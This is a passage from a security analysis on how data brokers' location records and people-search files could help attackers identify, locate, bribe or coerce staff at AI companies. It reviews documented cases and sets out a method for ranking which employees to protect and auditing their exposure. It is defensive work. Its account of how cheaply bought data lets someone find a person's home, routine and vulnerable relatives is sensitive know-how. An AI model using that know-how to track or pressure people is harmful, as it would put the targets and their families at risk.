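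The same samples contained 9,600 location records from 543 devices on the grounds of NATO's headquarters. *Targeting the EU* reports that a NATO representative said the alliance had taken measures against the risk, but he refused to describe them. He then asked the reporters not to link any phone at the headquarters to a named person or another place. NATO evidently took the danger seriously, but its measures had not kept hundreds of phones out of the data. Many of those phones could have belonged to visitors, and an employer's rules for its staff may not cover them.

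### What US Central Command confirmed

The most direct official evidence that hostile states use commercial location data comes from US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. Legislators asked whether it knew of adversaries using such data against US personnel in its region. It replied on 14 April 2026 that it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries exploiting the data to target or surveil personnel, and that it had passed the reports to the staff responsible for protecting the troops.

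In its four-sentence answer, Central Command did not name the adversary, describe an incident, or say whether the adversary bought the data, stole them or obtained them through a front company. "Target or surveil" could mean anything from watching a barracks to aiming a missile, and the answer does not indicate that an attack followed. A threat report is also an intelligence claim, which may turn out to be wrong.

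Senator Wyden (2026) and 13 other legislators published the answer in May with a letter that mainly urged the Pentagon to change its phone settings. They wrote that the military had confirmed that adversaries were exploiting the data to target troops, and that those adversaries could still buy it. But Central Command had confirmed only that it had received reports, and had not mentioned a purchase. According to Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, the legislators asked for more information and did not get it. The CSIS analysis suggests that the adversary was Iran or, less likely, China or Russia, but this is a guess based on where the troops were.

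The reports are plausible because others had already shown that the method works. In 2016 a defence contractor showed senior US officers that it could use commercially available location data to follow phones from special forces bases in the United States to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, which was reportedly a staging area for US and allied forces. New York Times journalists later used a location dataset they had been given to follow military officials with security clearances as they drove home and law enforcement officers as they took their children to school. Police searches with Webloc are better documented than either case, but in those searches the authorities did the tracking.

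Governments have begun to warn private employers as well. In 2026 Germany's domestic intelligence agency told defence and security companies that foreign services could obtain enough location data to work out their employees' homes, commutes and movements. These companies are more like AI companies than an army is, because their staff live in ordinary neighbourhoods and use their own phones. However, the agency was describing a risk, and the CSIS analysis of its warning mentions no German employee whom a foreign service had found this way.

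### The outing of a Catholic official

In July 2021 the general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, its most senior staff member, resigned as a Catholic news site, The Pillar, prepared to publish a report about him. The site had used phone location data to link him to the gay dating app Grindr. Sherman and colleagues write that a nonprofit group bought the data, which seemed to come from Grindr and similar apps, searched it for him specifically and followed his movements.

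This is the clearest case of purchased location data leading to harm. The people behind it identified a man's phone, learned where it went and found something he had kept private, which are the same steps a blackmailer would take. They then exposed him, and no public account describes them first demanding money, information or a favour.

An attacker may also aim only to expose someone, for example to force an executive or a policy adviser out of an AI company. This would take an embarrassing fact and a willing publisher, but not the target's cooperation. The company's controls on access to model weights would not help against such an attack. It would help more if the employee knew in advance that the company would stand by them.

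### The cartel and the FBI official

The best-documented case of intimidation dates from 2018 but became public only in 2025. The Star's *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) reports an account by the US Justice Department's inspector general of how a hacker working for the cartel identified an FBI official at the US embassy in Mexico City. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain the phone's location and a record of calls made and received. The hacker also got into the city's surveillance cameras, followed the official and saw whom the official met.

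The cartel used this information to intimidate people around the official who were potential sources or cooperating witnesses, and in some instances killed them. An attacker could similarly watch a well-protected executive at an AI company to find a less protected colleague or relative.

This case is weak evidence about data brokers. *Mexican drug cartel hacker spied on FBI official's phone*, a news report on the audit, notes that the inspector general does not explain how the hacker obtained the phone data. Advertising data do not normally include a list of calls, so the data seem more likely to have come from a phone company's records or a compromised phone than from a broker. If so, disabling the phone's advertising ID would not have protected the official's contacts.

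### The Minnesota shootings

In June 2025 a gunman shot two Minnesota legislators and their spouses in their homes, killing state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband and wounding state senator John Hoffman and his wife. Investigators found several notebooks in a vehicle they linked to the suspect.

In an affidavit filed with the charges, the FBI (2025) alleged that the suspect's preparations included identifying websites that let users look up home addresses and the names of family members. According to the affidavit, one notebook listed 11 people-search sites. Investigators also found the names of at least 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address written next to her name. These are allegations made at the time of the arrest, not a court's findings.

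Even if these claims are true, they do not establish where the address came from. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was unclear whether the suspect had used the people-search sites or public sources connected to the state. Legislators' addresses are sometimes on official pages, so the list of sites may record a plan, a failed search or the actual source. Jeff Jockisch, a data broker specialist, told the cybersecurity news site The Record that the evidence that the accused had used brokers was "overwhelming". His company sells digital protection to executives, so he has a commercial interest in the risk. The experts The Record consulted agreed that no previously recovered evidence had linked a data broker so strongly to the murder of a public official.

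In a similar, earlier attack in July 2020, a man who had found information online about Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her home, shot her husband and killed her 20-year-old son. Sherman and colleagues do not specify which websites he used.

If the suspect in Minnesota used the listed sites, he could have looked up the addresses for free or for a small fee. Neither attack required location records, an advertising ID or skill in re-identification. For a company worried about its employees' physical safety, named address records are therefore a more urgent problem than phone traces, even though phone traces reveal much more about a person's life.

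### What the Gravy Analytics breach changed

All the protections that Duke encountered depended on a broker deciding whom to sell to, which may matter little if the data is stolen. In January 2025 hackers broke into Gravy Analytics, an American location broker whose subsidiary Venntel sold data to US government agencies, and posted a sample online. Gravy's parent company told Norway's data protection authority that an intruder had taken files from its cloud storage. The security researcher Baptiste Robert counted more than 30 million location points in the sample, including some from phones at the White House and on military bases.

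Theft bypasses both checks on customers and promises about sensitive places. A broker that refuses to sell records from a military base may still have them on its servers, a possibility one of Duke's contacts could not rule out, and a thief would take those too. Each customer's copy of the data can also be stolen.

Because of the breach, records of an AI company employee's past movements may remain in circulation even after every broker has agreed to delete them. The company can still reduce the data its employees' phones release from now on, but it cannot recall an old file that shows where an engineer slept in 2024. An exposure audit that checks only what brokers currently sell would miss that file.

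The Gravy theft shows that location data can leave the commercial market, but no public account links the stolen records to a threat against a particular person. Like the Duke purchases, it is therefore evidence only that the data are available.

### Which of the five steps each case proves

Measured against the five steps from identifying an employee to obtaining access, the cases compare as follows.

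| Case | How the data were obtained | Steps the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Duke study | Bought | Identifying people and locating their homes, if the records are accurate; hints of material for threats |
| Occupation segments | Broadcast in advertising auctions | Narrowing the search for people to identify |
| US sites in Germany | Free sample from a broker | Locating phones; possible material for threats |
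| EU officials | Free samples from brokers | Identifying and locating, with two people confirming the records |
| Central Command | Commercial data, method of acquisition unknown | Locating, according to threat reports |
| Catholic official | Bought | Identifying, locating and finding damaging material |
| FBI official in Mexico | Unknown for the phone data, possibly from a phone network; cameras hacked | Identifying, locating and applying pressure |
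| Minnesota shootings | People-search sites or other public sources, according to allegations and press reports | Locating the victims' homes |
| Gravy Analytics | Stolen | None by itself; it supplies data for the early steps |

None of these cases reaches the last step, coercing someone into providing access. Only the cartel is known to have applied pressure, and it did so to silence witnesses, not to gain access through them. The harms in the other cases were one outing and two armed attacks. Together, the cases support the view that outing and physical attack are documented more often than blackmail for access.

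Blackmail may be no rarer than murder or published exposure, but it is less likely to become public because the blackmailer and a victim who gives in both have good reasons to keep quiet. The cartel's use of phone data took seven years to become public, and it did so through a government audit rather than a victim's complaint. An AI company that has never heard of such a threat against its employees may have had none, or its employees may not have felt able to report one.

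## How people with valuable access are pressured, and how often it works

In November 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian whom it accuses of watching employees of a Silicon Valley technology company for the Russian government. The court papers don't name the company, but *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that Bloomberg and NBC News identified it as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. This is the closest public case to the threat that AI companies worry about. Palantir doesn't build frontier AI models, but its staff are a fair stand-in for frontier AI staff because they work in the same region and interest a foreign state mainly for what their employer makes.

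D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026), and his next hearing is on 17 December, so the prosecutors' claims about him are still allegations.

### The files on Palantir employees

*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the court papers. According to the papers, D'iu's handlers recruited him through Telegram, and he entered the United States illegally from Mexico in the summer of 2026. They had him visit coffee shops near Palantir's Palo Alto office, where he photographed employees' laptop screens and carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that the handlers could control remotely. Prosecutors have not said whether the equipment collected anything.

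The handlers later sent D'iu to employees' homes. They gave him "target packages" on particular employees, including one executive. Each package listed the employee's relatives, career and home address, and assessed the employee's "strengths and weaknesses". D'iu posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there.

On 3 September he followed a company employee as she drove from the Palo Alto office towards San Francisco. She tried to lose him, and he made illegal turns and ran a red light to keep up. After nearly 30 miles she called the emergency services and found a police officer, and he gave up. Security footage suggested that he had tried to follow two other employees in the days before. He told the police he had wanted to ask the woman on a date. He then changed cars, bought a new SIM card, left California on his handlers' orders and came back several weeks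 later.

When FBI agents searched his home in October, they found a notebook with ten handwritten addresses and profiles of at least three employees. Maxwell writes that many of the ten addresses were employees' homes, while The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026) says that only some were. The four addresses in the handlers' messages all belonged to employees.

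The source of the addresses is unclear. Investigators found that D'iu had used Google to look for employees' homes. One belonged to a senior executive, according to Miller's *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*. Such searches often lead to people-search sites, so he may have used a broker's records without paying for them. But nobody has explained how the handlers compiled their profiles, and no published account mentions a data broker or purchased location records.

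If anything, his methods suggest that the handlers lacked good location data. Someone who could see where a phone is kept overnight would have less need to send a man to the door or follow a car for 30 miles. The inference is weak, though, because the pursuit may have been meant to frighten the woman.

No one has alleged that D'iu or his handlers made a demand. In the affidavit supporting the charges, FBI agent Wong (2026, *Criminal Complaint*) describes a scheme to "research and stalk" employees to gather information. The stalking law he cites covers surveillance intended to harass or intimidate, so prosecutors do not need to prove blackmail. RIA Novosti, citing Bloomberg, reports that no confidential Palantir information leaked.

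Of the five steps from data to access, the allegations cover identifying and locating employees and perhaps searching for something to use against them. An assessment of someone's weaknesses would be useful to a blackmailer, but also to a recruiter offering money.

### An engineer with a recorder, and emails from false colleagues

Two other cases from autumn 2026 involve frontier AI companies more directly. On 13 October the Justice Department said federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a court filing describes regular contact between Alfozan and a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool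 to find out about executives' visits to the country and which executives were likely to meet its ministers.

Prosecutors later also alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). They also allege that his wife and infant son left the United States on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

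His lawyer disputes this picture, calling the arrest a surprise and describing Alfozan as proud to work at OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The claim of Saudi backing also deserves some caution, because prosecutors made it while asking a judge to keep him in custody as a flight risk, which gave them a reason to stress his foreign ties (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*).

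If the allegations are true, the employee was recruited with a job offer and favours. Nobody has alleged a threat. A recruiter would not have needed a data broker to find him, because his work history was on his LinkedIn profile, which Combs (2026) used as a source in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*. The alleged searches concerned executives' dealings with a government, which gives some support to the idea that AI staff attract foreign interest for reasons other than model weights.

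The other case involved deception. The security firm Proofpoint found that a group it calls TA419, which it links to China, had impersonated real AI insiders in emails to get into the accounts of AI policy experts. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a February message in which the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. From July they impersonated two former US officials and invited experts to join an AI policy panel that did not exist. Later messages carried malicious files or tried to trick people into handing over passwords.

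Fewer than ten people received the emails. Proofpoint took the choice of targets as a sign that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes policy rather than to steal technology. Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the servers and the targets, and China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. No purchased data appears in the case, but an email like this works only if the sender knows who would plausibly write to the recipient and about what, and personal profiles can supply that information.

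### Violence at executives' homes

Some of the people who threaten AI companies are not seeking access. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a report that a man previously involved in anti-AI activism might attack them. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas. They alleged that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and that he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors.

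As with the address lists in Minnesota, such a document does not show where the addresses came from, and journalists had written about Altman's houses for years. The attacker made no demand for information or access, but the attack makes threats against other staff more credible. An engineer who receives a photograph of her front door in 2026 has reason to take it seriously, even if the sender is bluffing.

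### The Tesla employee who reported a bribe

In 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov tried to recruit an employee of a company in Nevada to put malware on its network. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware into a Computer Network*, Kriuchkov's group planned to copy the company's data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. He pursued the employee from about 16 July until 22 August, when agents arrested him in Los Angeles. Elon Musk soon confirmed that the company was Tesla.

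Kriuchkov offered a Tesla employee a million dollars. The employee told Tesla, Tesla told the FBI, and the employee kept meeting Kriuchkov while agents gathered evidence. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021.

The group tried to bribe an insider and planned extortion only against the company. The case shows how much depends on what the approached person does in the first few days. The insider had suitable access and the group had a large sum to offer, but it got nothing because he reported the offer. Similarly, the police were not investigating D'iu until the woman he allegedly followed reported what was happening.

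These two outcomes are a poor guide to how often people report, because an approach that succeeds is less likely to become public.

Reporting a bribe is also easier than reporting a threat. Someone who turns down a million dollars loses nothing they already had, and reporting the offer makes them look honest. Someone blackmailed with photographs of themselves at a clinic or brothel may have to tell their employer about the visit, and a parent whose child has been threatened may believe that calling the police will get the child hurt.

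### What moved American spies

The best long-run figures on why insiders betray secrets come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department research office. Its 2008 report *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, by Katherine Herbig, covers 173 Americans who had spied since 1947. Money was the leading motive for much of the Cold War. Among spies since 1990 with a single clear motive, 57 per cent acted out of divided loyalty, meaning an attachment to another country, and only 7 per cent acted for money. Eighty per cent of all the spies since 1990 received no payment.

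Coercion accounts for a small minority of the cases. Herbig also found that two thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered, so at most a third can have started under pressure. Foreign services sometimes use threats later to stop a willing spy from quitting.

An insider who acts out of ideology or divided loyalty wants the operation to succeed and will look for ways around the employer's controls, while one who acts out of fear has every reason to do the minimum and look for a way out. Money falls in between, because a paid spy will continue only while the payments seem worth the risk.

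Many spies had more than one motive, so the categories are less distinct than the percentages imply. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, is the standard example of sexual blackmail. In the mid-1950s the KGB, the Soviet security service, photographed him with other men, when sex between men was a crime in Britain. He passed naval secrets to the Soviet Union for about seven years. The KGB also paid him, and he enjoyed the money, so a database could reasonably list his motive as either blackmail or money.

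The KGB tried the same trap on the American columnist Joseph Alsop in Moscow in 1957. Alsop told American officials what had happened and refused to cooperate. The KGB had similar material on both men, but Alsop had powerful friends he could tell, while Vassall thought he had nobody.

PERSEREC's figures have a selection bias, because they cover only spies whom the authorities found out about. Suppose that 5 in every 100 known spies acted under coercion, and that coerced spies are only a third as likely to be discovered as the rest. For every 5 known coerced spies there would be 15 in reality, compared with 95 others, and the true share would be:

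15 ÷ (15 + 95) = about 14%

The 5 and the one third are invented, and nobody knows the real discovery rates. Coercion could also be overrepresented in the files, because frightened people make mistakes and sometimes confess. Under most assumptions coercion remains a minority motive, though perhaps a more common one than it appears in the files.

The file also lists only people who became spies, so it leaves out failed attempts at coercion. Someone who reports a blackmailer never becomes a spy, so Alsop would not be in it even if he had held a security clearance. If foreign services had threatened ten Americans and recruited one, the file would contain one case of coercion, the same as if they had threatened only one. The figures therefore show that coercion produces few known spies, but they cannot show how often it works.

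Most people in the file also differ from AI staff because the government had vetted them for debts, secrets and foreign ties before giving them access. Vetting removes some of the people a blackmailer would choose, and an AI company may not vet its engineers as thoroughly. It also employs many foreign nationals, whereas PERSEREC studied only Americans.

### Pressure through relatives abroad

Governments that control where an employee's family lives have leverage over the employee that data brokers don't sell. Wong's affidavit against D'iu mentions an earlier case as an example of how Russian intelligence finds and handles its agents. In that case, a Mexican citizen travelled to Miami in February 2020 to get the number plate and parking place of an American's car for someone he believed to be a Russian official.

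A scientist working in Singapore, who had no background in spying, pleaded guilty in 2022 after doing what a Russian official asked. According to US prosecutors, his wife in Russia and two daughters had been unable to leave the country, and the official, who knew this, had suggested that he and the scientist could help each other. The official needed only to know that the family was in Russia, which the Russian state could find out from its own border records.

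China has used relatives to pressure people in the United States. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return home. The organisers had flown his elderly father over from China to persuade him. Someone also left a note at his house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. He stayed in the United States. One of the three convicted men was a private investigator who had helped find where the family lived.

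Relatives can also be of interest for their own sake. *Irvine Woman Pleads Not Guilty to Espionage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a California woman pleaded not guilty to charges of acting as an unregistered agent for China. Prosecutors accuse her of spying on family members of Taiwan's president. The charges concern surveillance, and the account mentions no threat to the family.

This kind of pressure differs from ordinary blackmail in two ways. The employee may have no secret, so asking staff about embarrassing facts would not identify the people at risk. And neither an AI company nor the local police can protect a parent in another country, so the employee has less reason to report the threat. This does not justify distrusting staff because of where they were born, since the Mexican scientist's family had done nothing except travel.

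Purchased data can help a government find out which employees of a foreign company have family in its country, though it adds little to the government's power over people already within its borders. An online career history that lists a university in that country gives a first hint, and a data broker's list of relatives may confirm the family connection.

### Kidnappings of cryptocurrency holders

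Criminals already use violence to make people hand over a valuable digital asset, cryptocurrency. The security firm CertiK verified 72 physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders around the world in 2025, up 75 per cent on the year before. Twenty-five were kidnappings, and 19 of the 72 took place in France. The total is small compared with the many millions of people who own cryptocurrency. It is probably also too low, because some victims pay and tell no one, and others may not mention cryptocurrency when they report a robbery.

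Attackers need to know who is rich and where they live, and leaked customer records contain both. In 2020 thieves stole customer data from Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, and the names, postal addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 buyers later appeared online. Some buyers then received messages threatening a visit to their homes.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers abroad to copy customer records. The records covered nearly 70,000 people and included addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet, and Coinbase refused to pay.

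Neither leak proves that a particular kidnapper used the data. Many victims had talked about their wealth online or ran well-known companies, so an attacker could have found them without the stolen data. The Coinbase case does show how bribery can help violent criminals, since bribed insiders produced the kind of file such criminals would want.

Kidnappers sometimes seize one person to extort another. In January 2025 a gang in France kidnapped a co-founder of Ledger and his partner, cut off one of his fingers and demanded cryptocurrency from another co-founder. The police freed both victims within days. That May, masked men in Paris tried to seize the daughter and grandson of the head of another cryptocurrency company. People trying to coerce an AI company's staff may likewise target an employee's partner or child, who has no access to the company's systems.

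Model weights are harder for a kidnapper to collect than cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency owner can often transfer a fortune from a phone within minutes, and the kidnapper can see it arrive and spend it. An engineer usually cannot send a model from home. She would have to go back to work, behave normally, get past the company's controls and perhaps persuade a colleague to approve a request, while the kidnappers hoped she had not told anyone. Even if she succeeded, an ordinary gang would need to find a buyer for the weights.

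The parallel holds better for algorithmic insights, because a captive can explain an idea on the spot. But the kidnapper cannot easily check the explanation, whereas it is obvious whether a transfer has arrived. A frightened researcher could describe a method that failed two years ago, and a skilled team might need weeks to find out. An attacker who wants reliable technical knowledge therefore has good reason to prefer a willing source.

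| | Cryptocurrency | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person hand it over alone? | Often | Only if the company's controls are weak | Often, if the person knows it |
| How long does it take? | Minutes | Days or more, with time to report | Minutes to hours for a short idea |
| Can the attacker check it at once? | Yes | Partly, by running the model | Rarely |
| Who can use it? | Anyone | Someone with suitable computers, or a buyer | An AI developer, or someone who can sell to one |

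### How likely is coercion?

Sceptics have a good case that AI companies should worry more about other things. Coercion produces few known spies, and those it does produce are resentful and may go to the police or hand over false information. A failed threat can expose an operation that took months to prepare, whereas a failed job offer looks like ordinary business. States can also break into computers or recruit willing helpers, and some can reach an employee's family at home.

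The recent cases mostly support this view. TA419 targeted email accounts. D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him out with Wi-Fi equipment that might have given them access to employees' computers. The royal in the OpenAI case allegedly offered a job. No one has described a threat being used to gain access in any of these cases.

Bribery, phishing and threats all begin with choosing a person, and cheap data makes that choice less expensive and better. An attacker can use the same file on an engineer to plan a bribe or write a believable email as easily as to make a threat.

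| Method | What the attacker looks for | Data that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Debt, gambling, sudden expenses | Credit data and audience segments |
| Appeal to ideology or loyalty | Strong views, ties to another country | Political and religious labels, career histories |
| Deception | Colleagues, interests, plausible reasons to write | Professional profiles, travel, contacts |
| Coercion | Secrets, a home address, vulnerable relatives | Location records, people-search files |

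A simple model shows why choosing well matters so much. Suppose that an attacker approaches employees one after another. Each approach succeeds with probability *s*, leads to a report with probability *r*, and otherwise comes to nothing, in which case the attacker moves on to someone else. If the first report ends the campaign, the chance that the attacker succeeds before then is:

*s* ÷ (*s* + *r*)

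In a made-up example, an attacker approaches people one at a time, more or less at random, and 1 per cent give in while 30 per cent report the approach. The chance that someone gives in before anyone reports is then 1 ÷ 31, or about 3 per cent. If data lets the attacker pick people of whom 5 per cent give in and 20 per cent report, the chance rises to 5 ÷ 25, or 20 per cent. If the company then makes reporting so easy that 60 per cent of those people report, the chance falls to 5 ÷ 65, or about 8 per cent.

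The same formula applies to bribes, lies and threats, with different values for the two probabilities. Threats probably have a higher *s* than cold emails when the attacker has something frightening, and nobody has good data on *r* for any of them. The model also overstates how well reports stop an operation. If the allegations against D'iu are true, he came back to the Bay Area after the woman's call in September and carried on until agents searched his home in October.

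The price of data matters more to some attackers than to others. D'iu allegedly received three cash payments of $15,000, on top of equipment and forged documents. The Duke researchers paid 20 cents per person for some of their military records, and at that price $45,000 would buy 225,000 records. A state willing to spend that much on one man would probably have paid for the addresses even if they had cost a thousand times more. Cheap data may let such an attacker search more widely for vulnerable people, but it has little effect on whether the operation happens.

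The price of personal data can determine whether a criminal gang or a lone extremist is able to target a particular employee. They have no intelligence service to compile profiles, so if they can't buy an address cheaply, they may have to give up or pick someone else. They are also less likely than states to be after model weights and more likely to use violence. Cutting the supply of data should therefore do more to protect employees' physical safety than to stop a determined state from stealing a model.

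As sceptics argue, bribery, deception and willing recruits will probably account for more lost secrets than threats will. Purchased data still matters because it can help attackers with all of these, but a company would misjudge its risk if it counted only blackmail attempts. An odd job offer or a stranger asking which floor someone works on may come from the same kind of attacker, and employees are likely to find both far easier to mention than blackmail.

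## Deciding whom to protect first and checking what is for sale about them

A company with 2,000 employees cannot protect them all equally, so it has to decide whom to protect first. The most useful order is to ask what each person could do if coerced, then who would want that done, and only then how easily a stranger could find that person. Almost everyone has an address or a phone in some broker's files, so a company that starts with the last question ends up with a long, unranked list. Checking how easily someone can be found also produces sensitive information, which a company should not create about people who don't need the protection.

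*Role Based Security Risk Assessment*, a checklist from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), follows a similar order. It starts with the organisation's critical assets, then covers the intent and capability of whoever threatens them, and then likelihood, impact and existing defences.

### Ranking roles by what their holders could do

To rank staff for protection, a company should start with the acts it fears, such as someone copying the model weights, explaining an unpublished method, changing a release decision or letting a stranger into an account. It should then list everyone who could do each act alone or with one colleague's approval. Job titles don't reliably show who belongs on these lists.

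NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* uses an invented manufacturer with about 500 people as its example. It considers five ways confidential information could get out, from a leaked customer database to stolen research. The company's contracted IT support staff have the necessary access in all five cases, while the research team has it in only two. It lists cleaners, visitors and suppliers among the people who could sabotage the production line.

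At an AI company, a ranking by title would probably miss these people:

| Role | What a coerced holder could do | Why a title hides it |
|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Grant access to someone else, or copy data through a maintenance account | Does not work on models |
| Executive assistant | Reveal travel, meetings and home addresses, or get a visitor past the usual checks | Looks junior |
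| Contractor | Anything their account or badge allows | May be missing from staff lists |
| Recent leaver | Explain methods from memory | No longer has an account |
| Policy staff | Reveal or influence the company's position on a rule | Has no technical access |
| Household member | Usually nothing directly, but a threat to them can move the employee | Does not work for the company |

Former employees are easy to overlook because closing their accounts seems to end the risk. NPSA's *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023) counts anyone who once had authorised access as an insider. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, who may not realise that something they remember is a secret. A company could keep offering them protection for as long as their knowledge stays valuable, which is only weeks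 for some methods and years for others.

Sherman argues that banning the sale of data about particular officials would fail because a buyer could turn to their staff, families and close acquaintances. A company has the same problem if it protects only the people on its own list and not their households. Pentagon officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had seen family members targeted during deployments (*Information Environment*, 2025).

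The company then has to judge which attackers would want what each person can do. RAND's attacker classes give a rough idea of the resources attackers have. An amateur is one person with a few days and up to $1,000, a criminal group is about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and a standard operation by a leading state service is about 100 people with a year and up to $10 million. The classes don't cover intent, and a lone extremist and a state may target different people. So it makes sense to rank staff separately for physical safety and for theft, because averaging the two rankings would hide people who are at the top of only one.

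### Multiplying four guesses

When the aim is theft or influence, the chance that coercion works on one person in a given year is the product of four probabilities: that an attacker identifies the person, approaches them, gets them to yield, and finds that their access is enough. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are invented.

| Role | Identified | Approached | Yields | Access suffices | Product |
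|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with access to weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Researcher who can pass on insights by talking | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0045 |
| Policy lead | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0009 |

The policy lead is easy to identify because the job is public, but can rarely deliver a decision alone. The researcher ranks first on probability because they can explain an idea without anyone's approval.

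Weighting the products by consequence can change the order. The engineer ranks above the researcher if losing the weights would be more than 1.8 times as damaging as losing the method (0.0045 ÷ 0.0025). The policy lead ranks above the engineer only if a distorted policy decision would be more than about 2.8 times as damaging as losing the weights. Executives will probably find it easier to agree on these ratios than to put a price on each loss.

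The calculation also helps to choose between defences. Halving the engineer's chance of being identified halves the product, to 0.00125. If access controls instead cut the last factor from 0.5 to 0.05, the product falls to 0.00025, a tenth of what it was, so they are clearly the better defence for the engineer. They do much less for the researcher, who can reveal what they know just by talking. The researcher's name may also be on published papers, so the company can do little to prevent identification. It can still make the researcher's home and family harder to find, which should lower the chance of an approach and give an attacker less to threaten.

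Headcount complicates the ranking. At these rates, a company with 20 such engineers would see two approaches a year and one success every 20 years. A company with 400 such researchers would see 40 approaches and almost two successes every year. That is hard to believe, because no such campaign against an AI company is publicly known. An attacker needs only one researcher and has no reason to approach dozens. If attackers approached four of the 200 researchers they could identify, the second factor would be 0.02 and each researcher's product would drop to 0.00045, below the policy lead's. The 400 researchers together would still carry more risk than the 20 engineers, with 0.18 expected successes a year against 0.05. Expensive individual protection should therefore go to the small team, and cheap measures should cover everyone in the large group.

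All four inputs are guesses, and if each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the engineer's product could lie anywhere between 0.00016 and 0.04. Published data don't narrow the range much. In a British study of insider cases cited by NPSA, 76 per cent of insiders had acted on their own initiative and 6 per cent had infiltrated the organisation deliberately. That leaves at most 18 per cent whom an outsider could have recruited or pressured after they were hired. Comparisons between roles are more reliable than the products themselves. In the table, the engineer and the researcher share three of the four guesses, so an error in any of those cancels out, as long as it is the same for both.

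The factors are not independent either. Suppose that a fifth of engineers would yield with probability 0.17 because of a debt, a secret or a relative abroad, and the rest with probability 0.02. The average is still 0.05, but an attacker with good data would approach the vulnerable fifth, and the product would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.0085, more than three times the original figure. Multiplying averages understates the risk most when the attacker is best informed. Defences can also shift the risk to other staff, since an attacker who learns that engineers can no longer copy the weights alone may turn to the administrators who manage their access.

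NPSA has staff score likelihood and impact in whole numbers from 1 to 5, plot the scores on a grid and put very-high-impact risks among the top priorities. The grid better reflects how little anyone knows, but it would not show that one defence is five times as effective as another. With either method, the company should follow NPSA's advice to write down the assumption behind each score and review the scores at least once a year. Otherwise, the company could drop a two-person rule without anyone noticing that a low score depended on it.

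### What an exposure audit involves

The next step is to check what a stranger could find or buy about the people near the top of the ranking. This requires written consent, because the employer will be looking up its employees' homes and families. The consent form should state what the searchers will look for, who will see the results and when the results will be destroyed. Employees may find it hard to refuse a manager, so someone outside their reporting line should ask, and the manager should never learn who declined.

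The search should cover:

- home addresses, phone numbers and relatives in people-search records and public registers;
- what the employee, the family and the company itself have published;
- personal details exposed in known data breaches;
- the location permissions and advertising settings on the employee's phones.

Companies tend to overlook what their own publications reveal about staff. GAO's investigators started with only a military press release that named and pictured a service member who had completed urban sniper training, and they found photographs of the person's relatives and a date of birth. A staff profile or conference biography could provide a similar starting point for finding personal details about an AI company's employee.

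Californians can also ask brokers directly what they hold. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher tried this with every broker on the state's register in 2024 and 2025. The researcher managed to send requests to 454 brokers, which took almost ten hours. Of these, 195 never answered, and only 22 supplied any information. One broker that never answered had offered the researcher's exact current address as an option in its identity quiz, so it plainly held data about the researcher. The team could not check the replies of brokers that said they had nothing. Even a truthful reply can be incomplete, because the law lets brokers leave out public information and data they collected more than a year earlier.

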